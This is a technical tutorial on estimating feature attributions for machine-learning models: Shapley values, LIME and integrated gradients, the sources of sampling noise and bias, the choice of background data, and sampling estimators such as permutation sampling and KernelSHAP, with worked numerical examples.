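# Reliability of feature attributions: sampling noise, approximation error and how to compare explanation estimators

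## What a feature attribution is and where its errors come from

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input (or feature) of a machine-learning model, that divides a prediction among those features. For example, a credit-scoring model might take an applicant's income, loan size and payment history and return a probability of default. The attribution gives each of the three a number for how far it moved that probability up or down. Attribution is post-hoc, meaning that it explains a finished model without changing it. Many methods only need to run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs.

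Attributions can be local or global. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global attribution because it describes how the model depends on feature $i$ for every possible input. The product $\beta_i x_i$ describes feature $i$'s contribution to one prediction, so it is local. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this product involves an implicit choice to measure every feature against a value of zero. That is a strange comparison if the feature is a person's height. For complex models, analysts often pool local attributions over a whole dataset to get global ones, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues did in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), and errors in the local attributions can then carry over.

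Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Among those already using explanations, feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The usual readers were machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often over-trusted and misused such tools, according to *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommenders.

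Readers mostly want a ranking of the features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, an early and popular method, with an illustration in which a doctor sees a short list of symptoms behind a prediction of flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For many readers, the whole explanation is the top-k set, the k features with the largest attributions in absolute value.

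Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained a loan refusal twice, using the same trained model, applicant and procedure. The prediction was the same both times, but one run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history. To see how this can happen, we need to know what the procedure is meant to compute.

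### Coalitions, value functions and the Shapley value

The most widely used definition of a feature attribution comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a joint profit among players. Here the players are the features, and a coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

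Present features keep the values they have in the input under explanation. Absent features are harder, because most models cannot run with gaps in their input, so something has to fill them. One option is a fixed baseline value for each feature. Another is to borrow values from the background data, a set of rows usually taken from the training set, and to average the model's output over those rows:

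$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $B$ is the set of background rows, $x_S$ holds the values of the present features and $b_{\bar S}$ the borrowed values of the absent ones.

With $v$ in place, the effect of adding feature $i$ to a coalition is the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, its marginal contribution. This usually depends on which features are already there. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ settles the matter by averaging over all coalitions that lack $i$:

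$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weight looks arbitrary but has a simple meaning, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added.

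Shapley showed that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$; interchangeable features get equal values; a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero; and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied a version of this uniqueness result to model explanation under the name SHAP. However, the uniqueness holds only for a given $v$, and the conditions don't determine the right way to fill in absent features.

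### A worked example with three features

Let the model be $f(x) = x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and the input be $(1, 1, 1)$, with absent features set to 0. The three features form eight coalitions.

| Coalition $S$ | Model input | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
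| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

For $d = 3$ the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Feature 1 contributes nothing when it joins the empty coalition or {3}, because the product $x_1 x_2$ is still zero without feature 2. It contributes 1 when it joins {2} or {2, 3}. Hence

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12.$$

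Feature 2 plays the same role as feature 1, so $\phi_2 = 1/2$. Feature 3 adds 1 to every coalition it joins, so $\phi_3 = 1$. The three values sum to 2, the difference between the prediction with all features present and the prediction with none.

Counting orders gives the same answer. In three of the six possible orders, feature 1 comes after feature 2, completes the product and receives the full credit of 1. It receives no credit in the other three, so its average is 1/2.

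### When exact values are within reach

The table needed $2^3$ rows. With $d$ features, the formula requires $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, which is 1,048,576 for 20 features. If each value uses 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million model calls. The calculation is easily feasible for ten features on a fast model, but infeasible for thirty without a shortcut.

Such a shortcut exists for some models. In a linear model every feature behaves like feature 3 in the example, contributing the same amount whatever else is present, and the sum simplifies to $\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the background data. Decision trees also allow a shortcut, because the output at any leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. An algorithm can treat each leaf as a small game among those features and add up the results,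 first over leaves and then over the trees of an ensemble. In the form Chen and colleagues describe, this algorithm, TreeSHAP, has no sampling noise and takes time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of background rows. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance attributions on their kidney-disease data alone.

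*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) examines when such shortcuts are possible. When absent features take baseline or background values, polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles with a numerical output, such as a forest's averaged score. The problem is computationally hard for neural networks, even with a single fixed baseline, and for tree ensembles that output a class label by vote. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists a few more specialised families with exact algorithms, including Gaussian processes, product-kernel networks and graph neural networks, but for other models practitioners estimate Shapley values by sampling.

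### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It generates many altered versions of the input by switching some of its parts off, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original one near the input. In the standard version the surrogate is a linear model $g$ that minimises

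$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the on/off pattern behind the altered input $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original. A cap on the number of features keeps the list short, and the surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. The altered versions are random draws, so a new run fits a slightly different surrogate. LIME and Shapley values are closer relatives than they look: Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if one replaces LIME's distance-based weights with a particular weighting of coalition sizes and drops the penalty on complexity.

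Integrated gradients suit models that have a gradient, neural networks above all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pick a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$, adding up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\,(x_i - x'_i)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x,$$

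where $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the three-feature example with a zero baseline they come to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as the Shapley values, but this agreement is not general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, while a Shapley calculation gives each feature one half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, and no amount of computation would make the two agree.

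### The target quantity and the estimator

For a fixed value function, the target quantity is the exact attribution that unlimited computation would give. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the target within a budget, which is the number of coalitions or model calls it may use. The approximation error is the distance between the estimate and the target.

That error has two parts. Write $\phi$ for the target and $\hat\phi$ for the estimate. Over many runs of the same estimator, the mean squared error splits exactly, as Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write it:

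$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

The variance measures sampling noise, which is how much the runs scatter around their own average. The bias is the difference between that average and the target. The standard error of a single attribution is its estimated standard deviation over repeated runs, so it measures scatter but not bias.

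The three-feature example shows the difference between bias and variance. Suppose an estimator draws one random order and records the marginal contributions along it. If feature 1 arrives before feature 2, the estimate is $(0, 1, 1)$; otherwise it is $(1, 0, 1)$. Neither estimate equals the true attribution, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, does, so the bias is zero. The variance is 0.25 for each of the first two features, for a total of 0.5. Feature 3 adds no variance because its contribution doesn't depend on which features arrived before it. A second estimator tests each feature alone and reports $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. It returns $(0, 0, 1)$ every time, so its variance is zero, but its squared bias is 0.5.

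So the two estimators have the same mean squared error, but averaging more runs improves only the first. Averaging 100 random orders cuts its mean squared error to 0.005 and the standard error of $\phi_1$ to 0.05. The second estimator gives the same result in all 100 runs, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy. Reruns measure only variance, so measuring bias requires the exact values or something very close to them.

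In practice, noise is often the larger part of the error. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census-income dataset 250 times with each of two versions of KernelSHAP, a regression-based sampler, and variance made up most of the error in both. A larger sampling budget reduces this part of the error.

### Five sources of variation

Two attributions of the same prediction can differ because of the choice of target, the background sample, the sampling of coalitions, numerical approximation, or retraining of the model. These sources need different remedies, and rerunning the software reveals only some of them.

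The choice of target is a decision, so it has no variance. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) divides it into how to remove features and how to summarise the model's responses once they are gone. Changing either one changes the correct attributions. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$, and the same is true of the three-feature example. If an absent feature 1 takes the value 1 instead of 0, the model reduces to $x_2 + x_3$ for every coalition, and the exact Shapley values become $(0, 1, 1)$. A single order produced the same values above as a noisy estimate of $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, so the values alone don't show whether they are exact or noisy.

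The background sample matters because few people average over the full training set. Suppose that features 2 and 3 are 0 in every row of the training data and that feature 1 is 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. A single background row then gives either $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ or $(0, 1, 1)$, even when every coalition is evaluated exactly. The target for the full data is the average of these two answers, $(0.25, 0.75, 1)$. Larger samples reduce the error, but it can still be substantial at ordinary sample sizes. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 background rows for a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten features. For the same applicant, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9 percent of comparisons. Their budget covered all 1,024 coalitions, so the disagreement probably came from the choice of background rows.

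Coalitions have to be sampled when there are too many of them, $2^d$ for $d$ features, to evaluate within the budget. The loan data behind the refusal described earlier have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which the procedure used at most 1,024. Each run uses a different sample, so the attributions vary between runs. Permutation sampling, which adds features in random orders, produces the same kind of noise.

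Numerical approximation errors arise without random sampling. Software replaces the integral in integrated gradients with a finite sum. With ten steps, each evaluated at its starting point, the example yields $(0.45, 0.45, 1)$ on every run. Auxiliary models that estimate how absent features would vary given the present ones also introduce approximation error. Chen and colleagues note that these estimates are generally biased. The size of the bias is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside synthetic data.

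Retraining is different because it replaces $f$ itself. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that use the features differently, so their attributions may differ even if each is correct for its own model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolates this effect by repeating the training with the same data split, explanation method and background. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly distinguishes explaining one fixed model from explaining the learning procedure, and adds an earlier source of variation, which is how missing data values are filled in. The main source of disagreement varies. In the comparisons by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explanation procedure on two datasets with fewer than a thousand rows, while the explanation procedure caused more on two with about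 45,000. An engineer debugging one deployed model can ignore variation from retraining, but a scientist who wants to learn which genes matter for a disease needs to account for it.

For global attributions, the choice of which rows to explain is another source of variation, according to *φ-Table* (2025).

A larger budget reduces the noise from coalition sampling, and more background rows reduce the noise from the background. Neither corrects the error that comes from estimating a quantity that does not fit the question. For example, Hwang and colleagues replaced random background rows with 100 cluster centres, a common way to compress the data. The attributions hardly changed from run to run, but on the ten-feature credit data they were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background attributions as those from random rows, because the cluster centres define a different value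 function.

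## Fix what is being estimated: absent features and background data

Approximation error is the distance between an estimate and its target, so measuring it requires defining the target first. For Shapley values, the target depends on the rule for filling in absent features and the data that rule draws on. Both are part of the definition of the value function $v(S)$, which is fixed before the software samples any coalitions.

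Sankaran (2026) sets out the three usual rules side by side in *SHAP Computation*. Here $x_S$ denotes the values of the present features, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes random values of the absent ones.

| Rule | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ for one fixed input $x'$ |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$ |

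Suppose a model uses height and weight, the person is two metres tall, and weight is absent. The baseline rule inserts one reference weight. The marginal rule uses weights from the whole population, including 45 kg. The conditional rule uses only the weights of people who are also two metres tall.

### Two correlated features, three exact answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always take the same value. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores feature 2. At the input $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, the rules give:

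| Rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three attributions are exact. The marginal and conditional rows differ only in the coalition $\{2\}$. The conditional rule takes into account that $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so it assigns feature 2 credit for the information it carries about $x_1$.

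Weaker correlation has a weaker effect. Take a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ and two normally distributed features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. The marginal attribution of feature 1 is $\beta_1 x_1$, and the conditional one works out as

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

The marginal and conditional values agree when $\rho = 0$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives conditional values of 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

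### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with a causal argument that separates a person's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. A person's height and weight share causes, but the algorithm's inputs are themselves the causes of its output, and a programmer can set one of them while leaving the others alone. The expected output after such an intervention is exactly the marginal $v(S)$. The conditional version also includes the effect of whatever the present features reveal about the absent ones. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation was the right quantity to begin with, and that attempts to improve the approximation are a mistake.

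Their experiments add less than their argument because they measure each rule's error on linear models against $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. This is the marginal Shapley value, so the test was almost certain to favor the marginal rule.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional values on different grounds. Shapley's conditions apply to $v$, and with conditional expectations they no longer carry over to the model $f$, so a feature the model never uses can receive a nonzero attribution. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but the other seven all received nonzero conditional attributions.

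They also found a practical problem with conditioning on exact values when data is continuous. Suppose each value in the explained row occurs nowhere else in the training data. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only that row, so whichever feature comes first in an order receives the entire attribution. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Averaging over nearby rows instead of exact matches can avoid this, but the attributions then depend on how close a row must be to count as nearby.

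The case for the conditional rule begins with the marginal rule's use of inputs that never occur, such as $(0, 1)$ in the binary example. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ make the same prediction for every case that can arise, yet their marginal attributions at $(1, 1)$ are $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$. The conditional rule gives $(1/4, 1/4)$ for both. Someone who wants to know how the code works needs to tell $f$ from $g$, but someone who wants to know how the features relate to the outcome in the data does not, because training could have produced either model.

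Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested one application of each kind. The first was a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. The second was a lasso, a regression that keeps few features and tends to pick one out of a correlated group. It predicted a simulated drug response from the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The response depended on 40 of those genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

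The loan result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal attribution equals the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its mean. The gene result is more informative, but an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well with marginal attributions. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

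Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional rule still gave that feature credit because it correlates with the others. Such credit could help an auditor detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a protected attribute. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it could also lead the auditor to conclude that the model uses an attribute that is not among its inputs.

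Researchers still disagree about the conditional approach. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls it fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard. There is less disagreement that conditional values are hard to estimate, since they require a distribution for the absent features given every possible set of present ones. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, train one network to supply all of these distributions, then average the model's output over samples from it. Any error in the estimated distribution carries over to the attributions (*ExplainerPFN*, 2026).

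The marginal rule is the better default for debugging a model or telling an applicant what drove a decision. The conditional rule suits questions about the data, provided someone has checked the estimated distributions. A fixed baseline makes sense when there is one natural comparison. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so only changeable features receive credit. But the choice of baseline needs a reason, because moving it from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ in the binary example changes both attributions to zero.

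### More coalitions do not repair a small background

Under the marginal rule, $v(S)$ is an average over background rows, and in practice the software uses a sample of them. Let $\phi(b)$ be the exact attribution with the single row $b$ as the baseline. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so the exact attribution for a background sample $B$ is the average of the single-row attributions:

$$\phi(B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \phi(b).$$

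If the rows are independent random draws, the standard error of $\phi_i(B)$ is $s_i / \sqrt{|B|}$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of $\phi_i(b)$ from row to row. The full error of an estimate $\hat\phi$ then has two parts:

$$\hat\phi - \phi = \underbrace{\hat\phi - \phi(B)}_{\text{coalition sampling}} + \underbrace{\phi(B) - \phi}_{\text{background sampling}}.$$

Sampling more coalitions reduces only the first part of the error. Even evaluating every coalition gives $\phi(B)$, the exact attribution for the background $B$, which can still differ from the attribution for the intended background.

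A linear model shows the size of the problem. The only random quantity in its attribution, $w(x_i - \bar b_i)$ for a feature with weight $w$, is the feature's mean over the background rows, $\bar b_i$. With $w = 0.5$, a feature standard deviation of 1 and 100 rows, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05,$$

whatever the coalition budget. Halving it takes 400 rows, and a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500.

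A standard error of 0.05 is enough to reorder features. Suppose two independent features have true attributions of 0.30 and 0.25, each estimated with this standard error. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, so roughly one background sample in four puts the features in the wrong order.

Predictions explained with the same background rows also share this error. If an analyst explains 1,000 predictions with the same 100 rows, the linear model's attributions for feature $i$ are all off by $w(\mu_i - \bar b_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean over the full data. This offset remains after averaging the 1,000 attributions, and rerunning the explainer with the same rows doesn't reveal it.

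Using more background rows requires more model calls. In Sankaran's example, explaining 100 predictions with ten features, every coalition and 100 background rows takes roughly three hours at a millisecond per call, and using 400 rows takes more than eleven hours.

A pilot run can estimate how many background rows are needed. It computes the attribution separately for each of, say, 50 random background rows and takes the standard deviation $s_i$ across rows for each feature $i$. The number of rows should then be at least $(s_i / \text{target standard error})^2$ for every feature that matters. If the pilot also samples coalitions, their noise inflates $s_i$, so the formula overestimates the number of rows needed. If the rows are drawn without replacement from a small training set, the error shrinks somewhat faster than the formula predicts and reaches zero when the background includes the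 whole set.

### Studies of background size

The SHAP documentation long suggested 100 random training rows as an adequate background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested that advice on 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict death in hospital and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed the explanations with each.

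For every variable, they computed the variance of the absolute attribution across the 100 backgrounds and summed it over the explained admissions. For age, the sum fell from 153 with 100-row backgrounds to 22 with 500 rows and 11 with 1,000. In theory, the variance should fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows. The median drop over their 21 variables was about thirteenfold, with a range from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium. The theoretical prediction is therefore roughly right, but not accurate enough to replace a pilot run for a particular feature.

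Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by total absolute attribution, divided each ranking into quarters and compared every pair of runs. A score for how consistently variables fell into the same quarter rose from 0.87 at 100 rows to 0.92 at 1,000. A stricter score, which also requires neighbouring variables to keep their order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. The study used one dataset and one model, and did not try to find an optimal number of rows.

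Hwang and colleagues tested larger samples, up to 1,600 rows, with a neural network on their ten-feature credit data. Two runs gave different sets of top three features in 49 percent of comparisons at 100 rows and in 19 percent at 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement almost completely. On the 16-feature loan data, about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons still disagreed with all 790 training rows, because the procedure also sampled coalitions.

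Applied papers often use a simpler check, increasing the background size until the attributions stop changing. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement-like materials, compared 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows, found negligible differences between the last two and chose 200. This check can understate the remaining error. In the linear example, if the 200 rows include the earlier 150, the attribution typically changes by only 0.02, while the typical error at 200 rows is still 0.035. Comparing attributions from several independent backgrounds of the chosen size would give a better idea of the remaining error.

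### Compress then explain

Random sampling is an inefficient way to summarize a dataset because, by chance, it picks too many rows from some regions and too few from others. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) choose the rows more carefully and then run the explainer as usual, which they call "compress then explain".

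The selection method is kernel thinning. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(a, b)$ that is close to 1 for similar rows and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel gives a distance between the full data $X$ and a smaller set $B$, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X, X)} - 2\,\overline{k(X, B)} + \overline{k(B, B)},$$

where each bar denotes an average over all pairs of rows from the two sets. The distance is small when every region has about the same share of rows in $B$ as in $X$. Kernel thinning takes the rows two at a time and sends one to each of two halves, favouring the assignment that keeps the halves alike. It splits the halves again until the sets are small enough, picks the best one and swaps individual rows wherever that brings the set closer to the full data. The result consists of real rows, and the procedure needs neither the model nor the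 labels.

Discrepancy matters for explanations because $v(S)$ is an average over rows, and a small discrepancy guarantees that averages of smooth functions are nearly correct. Baniecki and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the error in $v(S)$. The bound describes the worst case, and one step of the proof needs a feature space of limited volume, such as features scaled to between 0 and 1, so the experiments are better evidence.

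For their main test, they used neural networks on five tabular datasets. They computed the reference explanation with the full validation set as background or, for large datasets, with a subset 20 times the size of the compressed set. They drew each kind of small background 33 times and scored the resulting estimates by their mean absolute difference from the reference attributions and by the share of the reference's top features (usually the top five) they also found. With KernelSHAP, compression cut the mean absolute error by 38 to 40 percent on four of the datasets compared with random rows. Across all the Shapley-based estimators in this test, the cuts ranged from 21 to 45 percent, and the share of correct top features also rose.

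Since random-sampling error falls with the square root of the number of rows, cutting it by 39 percent would take about 2.7 times as many random rows. This fits the reported finding that random sampling needed two to three times as many rows to match the compressed sets. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second.

Compression does not always make the feature ranking more consistent. In the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, it reduced disagreement about the top feature on the large credit dataset but not on two small ones. Categorical features also need care because the kernel relies on numerical distances. Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on its average outcome.

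### Why K-means changes the target

K-means also shrinks the background, but it replaces groups of similar rows with their centres. This doesn't affect the attributions of a linear model, because centres weighted by group size have the same mean as the original rows, but it can change those of a nonlinear model. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and the background rows are $-1$, 0 and 1, the average output over the rows is 2/3, so the single feature's attribution at $x = 2$ is $4 - 2/3 \approx 3.33$. K-means with one cluster replaces the rows with their centre, 0, and the attribution becomes 4. Using more coalitions or reruns won't correct this error, because the centre leaves out the spread within the cluster. K-means attributions can therefore be very stable and still far from those for the full background.

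Implementation details also change what is being estimated. The software that Hwang and colleagues used rounds each coordinate of a K-means centre to the nearest observed value, which can produce a row that matches no real case. KernelSHAP then weights the centres by cluster size, but the permutation-based explainer counts them equally. K-medoids uses real rows as centres, but when Baniecki and colleagues tried it, it did not consistently represent the data better than random sampling.

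Using K-means is nevertheless common advice. The SHAP software's warning about large backgrounds lists it as an option, and Yuan and colleagues mention it as a way to get a representative sample. K-means is reasonable if the centres are the intended comparison, but it is a poor choice if they are meant to represent the training data.

Choosing background rows that resemble the explained case has a similar effect. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) used such rows to explain unusual energy readings. On data from a medical clinic, this reduced the variability of KernelSHAP attributions by 36 percent compared with random rows. But the attributions then explain why a reading differs from similar readings instead of typical ones. That comparison may well suit an anomaly better, but the lower variability doesn't make the attributions more accurate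 for the original comparison with typical readings.

### What to record

Four items fix the target and the background sample, and they belong next to every reported attribution:

- **Removal rule.** For a baseline, give the reference input itself. For the conditional rule, name the method that estimated the distributions and the number of draws per coalition.
- **Background source.** State the dataset and any filter, and how the rows were chosen: at random, by kernel thinning, by K-means or by similarity to the explained case.
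- **Background size.** Give the number of rows the explainer used, which can be smaller than the number it received. Baniecki and colleagues quote a report that the SHAP software's exact and tree explainers draw 100 rows at random from any larger background, so even an "exact" attribution may rest on a sample.
- **Seed.** Record the seed for the background draw separately from any seed for coalitions, and save the row identifiers too, since a different software version may draw different rows from the same seed.

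## Estimate Shapley attributions by sampling, and decide when to stop

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate every one, practitioners mostly use two estimators. Permutation sampling averages marginal contributions over random feature orders, and KernelSHAP fits a regression to random coalitions. The budgets below count coalitions, each of which takes one model call per background row.

### Permutation sampling

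Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records each feature's marginal contribution. The estimate of $\phi_i$ is the average of feature $i$'s contributions over $n$ such orders.

Here are three orders for the three-feature model $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with a zero baseline:

| Order | $v$ along the way | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
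|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The exact values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Feature 1's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so it has a standard deviation of 0.5. After $n$ independent orders the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_1) = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}},$$

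which is 0.05 at 100 orders and 0.01 at 2,500. Each further decimal place costs a hundred times as many orders.

Each order passes through $d + 1$ coalitions, but the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each order adds at most $d - 1$ new ones. For 20 features, 2,500 orders add at most 47,500 coalitions, which takes 4.75 million model calls with 100 background rows. The exact calculation takes about 105 million.

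For a real model, we don't know the standard deviation in advance, so we usually estimate it with the sample standard deviation of the recorded contributions. If feature 1 contributes 1 in six of ten orders, the estimate of $\phi_1$ is 0.6, the sample standard deviation is 0.52 (the true value is 0.5) and the standard error is 0.16. With very few orders, the estimated standard error can be badly wrong. Three orders have a one-in-four chance of all giving feature 1 the same contribution, which makes the estimated standard error zero when the estimate of $\phi_1$ is actually off by 0.5.

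Errors in different features' estimates are also correlated. Features 1 and 2 share a credit of 1, so overestimating one means underestimating the other by the same amount. After 100 orders, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, but the difference between them has a standard error of 0.10, rather than the 0.07 we would get by treating the errors as independent.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

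KernelSHAP gets to the Shapley values by a less obvious route. It approximates $v$ with an additive model, in which every feature adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$ whenever it is present, and chooses the amounts by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

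The weights are the Shapley kernel,

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

When the sum includes every coalition, these weights make the best-fitting $\beta_i$ exactly equal to $\phi_i$. The additive model is constrained to match $v$ on the empty and full coalitions because the formula gives them infinite weight.

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. For ten features, a coalition with one feature has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the weight of a coalition with five. For three features, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, 1/3. The additive model with amounts $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ differs from $v$ by 0.5 on four of the six and matches it exactly on the other two, and no other amounts that sum to 2 fit better.

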